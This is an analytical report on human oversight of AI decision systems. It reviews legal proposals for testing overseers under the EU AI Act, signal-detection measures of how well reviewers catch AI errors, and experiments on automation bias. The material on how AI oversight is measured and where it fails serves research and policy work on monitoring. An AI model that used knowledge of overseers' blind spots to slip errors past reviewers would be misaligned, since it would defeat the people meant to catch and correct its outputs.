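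Walter also wants the tests to show whether feedback on past decisions makes overseers better. He draws on an online experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton, in which feedback improved people's decisions and an explanation of the algorithm did not. He considers feedback most promising where the algorithm, task, data and person stay the same, and he accepts that it will not always be feasible. For example, an official who refuses someone a benefit may never learn whether the refusal was right.

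Walter proposes that the Act limit or prohibit human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm, makes harm worse or introduces new bias. He does not say what should then happen to the AI system. Removing the human makes sense if the system does better alone. In Michigan, it would have led to more false accusations, and the right response to a failed test would have been to withdraw the software.

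Walter contrasts his proposal with Green's and wrongly cites Green for the view that human oversight should be abandoned altogether. Green writes that the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight" and let algorithms operate by themselves. Both think nobody should rely on oversight without testing it, but they disagree about what should happen when oversight fails the test. Walter's mechanism restricts the human's part in the decision, while Green's keeps the algorithm out of it.

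### Deciding what the human is for

Both tests assume that the human is there to make decisions better. Crootof and colleagues, three American law professors, list nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind. A human may:

- correct errors, adjust for individual circumstances or counter bias;
- take over or stop the system when it breaks down;
- give reasons for a decision;
- protect the dignity of the person it affects;
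- bear responsibility for it;
- show that somebody has done something about a worry;
- slow the process down;
- keep a job that automation would otherwise remove;
- help people deal with the system.

These roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions needs insight into the system but no power to change what it does. Someone who only takes the blame may need neither. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state the role, or to make the organisation state it. An organisation that defended its description well could earn lighter scrutiny, and one that refused to describe the role could face fines or a presumption of bad faith.

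Such a declaration would make an effectiveness-based duty harder to evade. Without one, an agency whose reviewers missed most errors could claim afterwards that they were there for the sake of dignity. An agency that had declared dignity as the purpose from the start could not also have told the public that human review made its decisions safe. The list also shows where the duty would be out of place. A legislature might want a human judge in every sentencing hearing out of respect for the defendant, and the judge's detection rate would be a very poor measure of whether that aim had been met.

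Crootof and colleagues also want regulators to look beyond the individual overseer. Many US states require doctors to consult an algorithm's risk score before they prescribe controlled drugs. The company behind the algorithm says its score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing. Such doctors might spot every wrong score in a laboratory test and still have good reason to follow wrong scores when treating patients.

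The professors criticise the 2021 draft of the AI Act for dividing duties between the system's provider and its user, which left nobody responsible for how the person and the machine perform together. The final Act gives deployers more duties but keeps the division.

Railway regulation is one of the better models for these proposals. US rules on train control systems require designers to allow for an operator's limited attention and memory, and companies to record their assumptions about human performance in a form they can later compare with experience in service. A welfare agency could similarly have its supplier record, before launch, an assumption that caseworkers would catch, say, 80 per cent of wrong outputs. An inspector could compare that figure with the actual rate a year later.

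Crootof and colleagues sketch how a regulator might govern police use of facial recognition if it had chosen a human reviewer as the safeguard. The regulator could allow police to buy only systems that meet a minimum standard of accuracy and have passed tests of how well people can intervene. It could also set training for reviewers and require reporting, testing or audits before and during use. Crootof and colleagues do not go as far as recommending this. Their regulatory models come from fields where failures kill people, and they accept that the burden of such detailed regulation may outweigh the benefits in other fields. In those cases, accuracy standards for the system or a right to contest its decisions may work better than a human in the loop.

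### Who checks the overseers

Overseers may fail because they lack the skill or have the wrong incentives. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, designs institutions to address both problems. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because its elections, courts and divided powers are built on distrust. Laux applies this idea to people who help make a decision, such as a doctor using a diagnostic tool, and to those who review decisions afterwards, such as an auditor.

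His principle of justification adopts Green's demand for empirical evidence that overseers are competent, and adds tests of how incentives affect them. Under a principle of transparency, organisations would publish the results in a form that laypeople can understand. He also wants technical standards under the AI Act to require disclosure of overseers' performance, which would let outsiders compare deployers.

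The other four principles are about power. Auditors would serve for limited periods, so that they don't need to please a developer to win the next contract. Groups would make some decisions, no oversight body would have unlimited authority, and people could appeal or go to court when oversight failed. Laux admits that these principles can conflict with competence, since an auditor may have to move on just as she has learned how a system works. He also thinks the two reviewers required by the Act's rule on biometric identification are too few if the aim is better judgment, and suggests adding a third.

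He is more cautious than Green about what tests can prove. Deaths and injuries are uncontroversial to count, but people disagree about what a fair decision is, and a report full of figures could create an illusion of certainty. He also thought that finding a duty to test overseers in the draft AI Act would be reading too much into it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) interprets the draft more strongly, taking "effectively" to set a minimum level that oversight measures must reach. A regulator who agreed would still have to decide what that level is.

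### How the proposals compare

Two recent papers address who is responsible for oversight rather than how to test it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should recognise how effective different oversight arrangements are and assign responsibility accordingly, so that overseers are not blamed for failures outside their control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) considers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It argues that if people cannot oversee agents effectively by reacting to the agents' actions, Article 14 requires providers to design for oversight in advance.

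In 2025, Spain's AESIA also recommended a forced error mode, and the EDPS proposed awareness checkpoints. Both regulators are more specific than the scholars about how to run a test.

| Proposal | Who bears the burden | What is tested | When | Who decides | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | The agency that wants the algorithm | Whether people can oversee it and whether it improves their decisions | In the laboratory before adoption, with monitoring afterwards | The public or an elected body | The agency may not build the algorithm into human decisions |
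| Walter | The provider, through the conformity assessment | Outcomes with the human against outcomes without | Mainly before the system goes on the market | Whoever carries out the assessment | The law limits or prohibits the oversight; the system's fate is left open |
| Crootof and colleagues, facial recognition example | The police and their suppliers, under rules set by a regulator | The system's accuracy and how well people can intervene | Before and during use | The regulator | Not specified; other kinds of regulation may replace the human |
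| Laux | Mainly public bodies that use AI | Overseers' competence and the effect of incentives | Before use, with later review | Auditors, appeal bodies and courts | Appeals and possibly liability claims |
| AESIA | The provider builds the test mode and the deployer runs it | Staff responses to deliberate errors | Before launch and in later training | The deployer | Not specified |
| EDPS | The organisation using the system | Operators' attention and their response to simulated anomalies | During use | Not specified, though external auditors would examine reliance | Investigators look for causes beyond the operator |

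Who judges the overseers could matter as much as how they are tested. The draft Act let many providers assess their own systems, so under Walter's plan a company might have judged its own overseers. Crootof and colleagues question whether self-assessment can keep industry from capturing the process. Green would give the public the final decision, but the agency would still design the experiments and write the report, and it could choose easy cases. An independent tester, or at least access to the raw results, would make either scheme more credible. None of the proposals sets a minimum detection rate, so a regulator adopting any of them would have to set that rate and decide how many false alarms to accept in return.

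## How to measure whether an overseer catches errors

To set a minimum detection rate, a regulator can use signal detection theory, a method from psychology. It describes how people judge whether something, such as a tumour on a mammogram, is present when the evidence is unclear. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers looking for errors in a system's output, and counts both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors.

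### Sensitivity and response bias

An overseer who reviews a wrong output either rejects it (a hit) or accepts it (a miss). If the output is correct, she either rejects it (a false alarm) or accepts it (a correct acceptance). Her detection rate is the share of wrong outputs she rejects, and her false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she rejects.

Both rates depend on how suspicious each output looks to her. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look ordinary, and some correct outputs look suspicious. Her sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Her response bias is how suspicious an output must look before she rejects it.

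The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(5%) is −1.645. An overseer who catches 70 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct outputs therefore has a d′ of 2.17. An overseer who rejects outputs at random rejects wrong and correct ones at the same rate, and so has a d′ of 0. The formula assumes that the overseer's suspicion follows one bell curve for wrong outputs and another, equally wide, for correct ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines d′ as the distance between the middles of the two curves.

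For response bias, *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a measure called β:

β = exp(−½ × d′ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)])

The same overseer has a β of about 3.4, which means she rejects an output when its appearance is at least 3.4 times as likely for a wrong output as for a correct one. A β above 1 means she leans towards accepting.

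Managers who want better oversight need to know whether they are changing their staff's threshold for flagging an error or their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell errors from correct outputs. Telling staff to be more suspicious lowers the threshold, so they catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs. To improve sensitivity, managers have to give staff better information, more time or other help in telling errors from correct outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI tools often overlook this difference, because they measure accuracy and agreement with the AI but not whether the tool's design moved the user's threshold.

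### Why a detection rate alone can mislead

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 2 per cent of them wrong, and one overseer reviews them all. She catches 140 of the 200 errors and misses 60, but she also rejects 490 (5 per cent) of the 9,800 correct outputs. If every rejection of a correct output creates an error, the agency ends up with 550 wrong decisions, compared with 200 without review. She would fail Walter's comparison of outcomes with and without the human, yet the agency could truthfully report that she catches most of the system's errors.

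Correct outputs outnumber errors by 49 to 1 here, so even a low false alarm rate leads to many bad overrides. With a detection rate of 70 per cent, she would need a false alarm rate below about 1.4 per cent to reduce the total number of errors. She would be more useful with a worse system, because if it got 20 per cent of decisions wrong and her two rates stayed the same, she would cut the number of errors from 2,000 to 1,000. An agency therefore needs to reassess its overseers whenever the supplier improves the software.

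When the decision is yes or no and the overseer has the final say, overriding a correct output always creates an error. The agency could instead send the 630 outputs she rejects to a second reviewer. About 22 per cent of them would contain an error, compared with 2 per cent of the original outputs, and a false alarm would mostly waste time.

Counting errors also treats both mistakes as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If the system accuses people of benefit fraud, a miss leaves an innocent person accused, while a wrong override lets a fraudulent claim through. In this example, the overseer does more good than harm if a miss is more than 3.5 times as bad as a wrong override (490 wrong overrides divided by 140 caught errors). Counting a wrong override as one unit of harm and a miss as ten, she reduces total harm from 2,000 units to 1,090. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information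 on Pharmacists’ Trust* applies similar reasoning to software that checks pills: a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, but a miss could mean that a patient gets the wrong drug. A wrong override can also be the worse mistake, as when an operator switches off a correct fire alarm.

The best threshold therefore depends on how rare errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains. For an overseer, the best β is the number of correct outputs per wrong one, multiplied by the harm of a wrong override relative to a miss. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the best β is 49, and an overseer with a d′ of 2.17 who uses that threshold catches only 24 per cent of the errors. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a wrong override, the best β is 4.9, close to the 3.4 in the example.

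The table compares overseers who are equally good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones (d′ = 2.17) but have different thresholds. The figures are rounded.

| Overseer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Wrong decisions at the end | Units of harm if a miss is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 200 | 2,000 |
| Very reluctant to override | 24% | 0.2% | 172 | 1,540 |
| The overseer in the example | 70% | 5% | 550 | 1,090 |
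| Very ready to override | 90% | 19% | 1,860 | 2,040 |

A regulator who required overseers to detect 90 per cent of errors, but set no limit on false alarms, would approve only the last of these overseers, who is also the only one whose results are worse than having no overseer in both of the final columns.

### How many errors a test needs

An overseer who catches 90 per cent of errors in the long run has a 4.7 per cent chance of catching 29 known errors in a row (0.9 to the power of 29). An overseer with a lower rate has a smaller chance. So if an overseer catches all 29, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that her detection rate is at least 90 per cent. A test that allows one miss needs 46 errors to support the same claim.

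| Detection rate to demonstrate | Errors needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the number of errors in the test in advance. A tester who starts with 29 errors, sees a miss and then extends the test to 46 gives a weak overseer a second chance to pass, so the confidence level no longer holds.

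Good overseers also often fail short tests. Someone who really catches 95 per cent of errors would fail a test of 29 errors with no misses allowed about 77 per cent of the time. With 61 errors and two misses allowed, she would still fail about 59 per cent of the time. An agency that doesn't want to dismiss competent staff needs a longer test.

The tester would also have to give the overseer 209 correct outputs, and she would have to accept them all, to show with the same confidence that her false alarm rate is below the 1.4 per cent she needed in the earlier example.

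Researchers adjust perfect scores slightly because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) adds half a hit and one trial, which turns 29 out of 29 into 29.5 out of 30, or 98.3 per cent. A perfect score on a longer test is lowered less and so gives a higher d′, so regulators can't fairly compare perfect scores from tests of different lengths.

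These calculations assume that the trials are independent. In practice, a tired reviewer may miss several errors in a row, and one who notices a planted error may look harder for the next.

The test errors must also resemble the ones the system makes. *Errors in visual search* found that people missed clearly visible targets more or less at random but tended to miss the same hard-to-see targets repeatedly. Suppose four in five of a system's errors are easy to spot, and overseers catch 95 per cent of those but only 10 per cent of the rest. Their true detection rate is 78 per cent, but a test containing only easy errors would put it at 95 per cent.

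Pooling results across a team can hide a weak reviewer. If nine reviewers catch 95 per cent of errors and a tenth catches 45 per cent, the team averages 90 per cent, but people whose files go to the tenth have much less protection. A test of 29 errors shared among ten reviewers gives each about three, and someone who catches only half of all errors would catch all three one time in eight. To make the 90 per cent claim about each reviewer, the agency would need at least 290 trials, 29 for each.

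When an agency plants its own errors, the tester already knows the right answers and can collect enough trials in a reasonable time. If the agency waited for natural errors instead, and the system made one error per 1,000 cases, it would take about 29,000 cases to produce 29 errors. A reviewer who handles 50 files a day would need 580 working days to get through them, and someone else would have to recheck all 29,000 to find the errors.

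### The prevalence effect

A tester who puts 29 errors into one afternoon's work makes errors far more common than they normally are, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this prevalence effect in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* by having people search cluttered images for a tool. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did.

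People miss more targets when targets are rare, mostly because they raise their threshold, the amount of evidence they need before reporting one. In the experiment behind *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 40 per cent when one in ten did. Their false alarm rate also fell, from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. These averages give a d′ of about 2.3 for common targets and 2.4 for rare ones, so people could still tell targets from other objects about as well.

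Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. This is probably an overestimate of the shift, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons were left out because they lacked the necessary data.

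The best evidence from real work comes from a hospital's breast screening service. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3 per cent to 1 per cent. Fourteen radiologists read the added cases, and none reported recognising one as planted. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers.

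The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six radiologists in the laboratory session found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those cancers were visible to someone who expected to find them. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20 per cent against 27 per cent, but that difference could be due to chance.

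Rarity may not explain the whole gap. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues think this knowledge should have made them less careful and so can't explain why they found more cancers. The hospital's overall figures also give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, which suggests that something besides the threshold changed. But the clinic figure combines 14 radiologists with different thresholds, which can itself lower d′. Each read only about eight test cases, too few to tell whether one of them accounted for many of the misses.

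A hospital that relied on the laboratory session would have reported a detection rate of 88 per cent, although its service caught only 70 per cent of the same cancers in normal work. A test that contains many errors to find therefore makes overseers look better at catching them than they are. It may also make overseers look more prone to false alarms than they are, so the tester can't correct the results by simply lowering every score.

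An overseer might catch most errors and still miss nearly all of the unusual ones. In a game where players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of the items each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players spotted these 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of cases, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The study behind these figures, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection fell steadily with each proportional drop in an item's frequency. Testing for this is difficult because a tester who plants many unusual errors makes them familiar to the overseer.

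The effect may be weaker in offices than in these experiments. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, because the feedback kept telling them that there had been nothing to find. Few caseworkers get such feedback. In some experiments without it, the effect disappeared, and when people sorted ambiguous items into categories, it could even reverse, so that they included more doubtful cases in a category as it became rarer. A caseworker's judgement of whether a score is reasonable may be more like sorting than like searching an image. Because feedback can affect the threshold, a tester who announces the answer after every file may change the behaviour he is trying to measure.

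In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. As the title indicates, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, overseers may need shorter shifts as well as reminders that errors occur.

The simplest precaution is to keep errors rare in the test. But at an error rate of 1 per cent, a test with 29 errors needs 2,900 cases, which is far too many for a training session. Testers therefore have reason to spread seeded errors through ordinary work over months, as Evans and colleagues did.

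### Errors that nobody can score

To record a hit or a false alarm, the tester has to know whether the output was wrong, and sometimes nobody can find out. For example, a Spanish police officer may raise a woman's risk score. If the police then protect her and no attack follows, the protection may have worked or she may have been safe all along, so the tester can't tell whether the officer caught an error or made one.

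Detection of unfair outputs is even harder to measure, because people may agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether an output was wrong. Langer and colleagues argue that signal detection theory can cover unfair outputs, but that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a bank's system assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups and approves exactly those who would repay a loan, 60 in group A and 40 in group B. The system has made no errors if fairness means lending to everyone who would repay, but it has treated group B unfairly if fairness means equal approval rates. If an overseer then approves ten more applicants from group B, the tester would score her decisions as ten false alarms under the repayment standard and ten hits under the equal-approval standard.

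More testing won't settle which standard is right. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Bambauer and Zarsky complain that AI policy documents give little guidance on choosing between them. If a regulator doesn't choose, each agency can pick the standard under which its overseers score best.

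Some unfairness also shows up only across many decisions. Gaube and colleagues cite monitoring fairness between groups as an example of oversight that relies on data gathered over days or weeks. Each test trial would then have to be a whole batch of decisions. If an overseer reviews one batch a month, 29 real trials would take almost two and a half years even if every batch were unfair, so a tester would have to make up batches with known disparities.

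If experts disagree only about how serious a fault is, the tester can give partial marks. Under fuzzy signal detection theory, an output with a moderate fault might count as 0.7 of an error. *A signal Improvement to signal detection* (2020) found that the standard formulas still work with such scores, but give higher sensitivity for ambiguous cases than ordinary scoring does. An agency could therefore improve its results by changing the scoring method, unless the regulator fixes the method in advance. Partial marks don't help with the bank's loans, where people disagree about whether there was any fault at all.

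A tester can plant errors that have a settled correct answer, such as a benefit calculated from the wrong income. But catching 95 per cent of those errors does not show whether an overseer would notice that the system treats one group unfairly.

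## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

In a controlled experiment, the researcher decides in advance which outputs will be wrong, so there is little doubt about what counts as a catch. The researcher can also change one thing at a time, such as the AI's accuracy or when people see its advice, and measure the effect. In most recent experiments of this kind, reviewers missed many of the errors, often more than half.

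### Doctors with a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The participants are described as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation tests, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0. In the last block, the picture of the heartbeat on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

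Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58 per cent of the AI's errors there. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone. In the other three they did better than the AI but worse than unaided listeners. The researchers could measure unaided accuracy because half the participants classified each sound before they saw the AI's advice.

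Anyone who realised that the AI had become useless could have scored 100 per cent in the last block by always choosing the opposite answer, since there were only two. But only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned a decline afterwards, and when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed one. Participants lost confidence in their own diagnoses faster than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

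Tiredness probably doesn't explain the fall in accuracy, since unaided accuracy held steady throughout. But the experiment provides little evidence about how well doctors oversee a good system, because the first block contained only one error. The last block combined wrong advice with a mismatched picture, so their effects can't be separated.

### Whether an AI label makes people defer

The doctors might have deferred just as much to a human colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this by showing 1,339 Greek teachers a wrong mark and varying only whether the label attributed it to a colleague or to an AI. Each teacher saw one exercise with five answers, already labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and others saw one that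 deserved 2, so it was too generous.

A teacher who left the mark unchanged would be 3 points from the fair mark. When the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's, teachers' final marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.6 points when it was labelled as the AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label added 0.3 points to the gap, or 22 per cent of the gap under the human label. The label made no detectable difference when the mark was generous.

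The teachers deferred somewhat more to a harsh AI than to a harsh colleague, but most of the gap appeared under either label. Their marks were further from the fair mark when the suggestion was too generous (1.8 to 1.9 points), whichever label it carried. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent. This explanation is less certain than the main result because the teachers answered the questions about competence after marking the work, and on average they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's.

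Radiologists in another comparison were more willing to correct a machine. In double reading, a second radiologist checks each mammogram after a first reader has given an opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from an AI. But screening was less accurate overall with the AI as first reader, at 80.8 per cent against 85.0 per cent, because the AI flagged more healthy women at its chosen threshold. A hospital could therefore show that its radiologists catch the AI's mistakes more often than their colleagues' mistakes, even if using the AI made its screening less accurate.

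### How much experience helps

The best-known result on whether experience helps comes from the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which the EDPS cites. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the details. The researchers made the first 10 AI suggestions correct, to build trust, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. These gaps look very large partly because they reflect both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

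A later study of brain scans avoided that problem by having the same people read each scan with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 cases. On scans where the AI reported a false finding, inexperienced readers saw nothing remarkable in 63 per cent of readings without AI but only 23 per cent with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63 per cent both times. With only 30 readings per group, the study can't show that false findings don't affect experts, but it does suggest that they mainly mislead beginners. If so, an agency that tested only its senior staff would overestimate how well its other staff catch errors.

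### Code, classroom ratings and hiring

Software developers now often review code that an AI agent has written. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the other two. The researchers warned participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

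Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, but participants with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less. The share resolved varied even more by defect than by skill, from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. A supplier that chose the test errors could therefore get almost any detection rate it wanted. Participants spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they resolved the defect, though they presumably spent some of that time repairing it.

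The size of an error also affects whether people catch it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. About a quarter of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the wrong ratings and 10 per cent of the correct ones. They caught 29 per cent of 2-point errors and 55 per cent of 4-point errors. An error counted as caught if the expert gave the AI's rating a low agreement score, which is easier than overturning a decision at work.

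Hiring experiments can test whether people notice a pattern of unfairness as well as single mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, some of them with advice from a simulated, racially biased AI. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that participants followed biased recommendations in 90 per cent of cases, although the study describes them as people, not recruiters. They may have missed the bias, or noticed it and not minded. In a more direct test, cited in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), about 60 per cent of participants failed to recognise that a hiring algorithm was biased even when prompted.

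*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. Recruiters who reviewed an AI's recommendations made them fairer to both sexes, raising a fairness score from at most 0.70 to 0.79. Recruiters who searched for candidates by hand scored 0.81, so reviewing the recommendations undid most, but not all, of the AI's unfairness.

### Catching errors and making better decisions

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone as finding that working with AI tends to improve results on tasks where people outperform the AI, and to worsen them where the AI alone does better. The 2025 paper's own experiment, on detecting lies, fits the second case. The model was 90 per cent accurate, but people who received its advice were right only 76 per cent of the time because they overrode it too often.

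The heart-sound experiment departs from the first half. In its last three blocks, doctors working alone did better than the AI, yet its advice still made them less accurate, possibly because they believed the AI was still good. If so, knowing that staff outperform a system on average is not enough to make its advice safe, especially when the system can deteriorate unannounced.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied how people handle disagreement with an AI. They reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. People who at first disagreed with it kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, but also 66 per cent of the time when it was right.

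The 80 per cent figure excludes errors that people agreed with from the start. In 100 average cases, the AI made 23 errors. People initially disagreed with about 13 of these and kept disagreeing with about 10, a detection rate of around 45 per cent. They also kept disagreeing with about 14 of the 77 correct outputs, a false alarm rate of about 18 per cent. Their final accuracy was therefore about 73 per cent, 4 points below the AI's. These are rough estimates based on averages across very different tasks, and they assume that nobody who agreed at first later changed their mind.

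The table lists these figures with those from the other experiments. It includes *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), in which people received AI advice through interfaces that varied in how much detail they showed.

| Experiment | Share of outputs wrong | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, last block (Schlicker and colleagues) | 100% | 58% | – |
| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | 20% to 46%, rising with experience | 18% to 20% |
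| Code (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Half of those that passed the checks | 39% | Not reported |
| Teaching videos (*EduPanel*) | About 25% | 44% | 10% |
| Interfaces with more or less detail (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | 25% | 39% | 28% |
| Ten sets of data (Berger and colleagues) | 23% | About 45% | About 18% |

The experiments used different definitions of a catch, so readers can't use the table to rank the reviewers. In the code experiment, for instance, someone who noticed a defect but could not fix it counted as having missed it.

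Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the person and the AI judged each case separately and a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled any disagreement. This arrangement was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, because it wrongly rejected far fewer correct outputs. But the second person sided against the AI in only 47 per cent of the disagreements where the AI was wrong, so the arrangement caught only about 6 of every 23 errors. A law that set only a minimum detection rate would therefore favour the less accurate arrangement. The more accurate arrangement also costs more, since a second person had to review 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

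### Which remedies raise detection

One of the most popular suggestions is to ask people to judge a case before they see the AI's output. The heart-sound experiment tested this by randomly assigning participants to judge first or to see the AI's recommendation first. Judging first brought no overall improvement. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, those who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm. But judging first clearly failed to protect participants from the AI's errors, and some gave up a right answer they had reached themselves.

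In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students also gave an opinion before they saw the AI's verdict and a heatmap of the areas it had relied on. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy still fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. Recording the operator's decision first, as the EDPS advises, is not a reliable way to make operators catch more errors, though it may help auditors.

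AI explanations have no better record of helping people catch errors. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) got a disappointing result with explanations in an online experiment, and later findings are mostly similar. Berger and colleagues examined 16 experimental conditions in which the AI explained itself, covering about 50,000 further decisions, and found no consistent improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

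*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how an explanation can appear to work. From one end of its range of interfaces to the other, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 68 to 77 per cent, but the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 44 to 35 per cent. Their ability to tell correct advice from wrong (sensitivity, or d′) was very low with both interfaces, at about 0.3 and 0.4. People had simply become more inclined to agree with the AI. Since the AI was right three times out of four, this made them more accurate overall, and a supplier could have presented the result as better oversight.

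For AI agents, the usual explanation is a log of the steps taken. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of people checking an agent's work. Focusing on the steps gave people useful context, but it could also encourage them to rely on the agent too much. A long list of sensible-looking actions can reassure people even when the final answer is wrong.

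Feedback looks more promising. After the first three programming tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants resolved rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. But everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. Participants also remained almost as confident as before, including about the code they got wrong.

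Any extra vigilance may fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. If the result holds up, an occasional reminder that the system can fail would help with the next case but not much beyond it.

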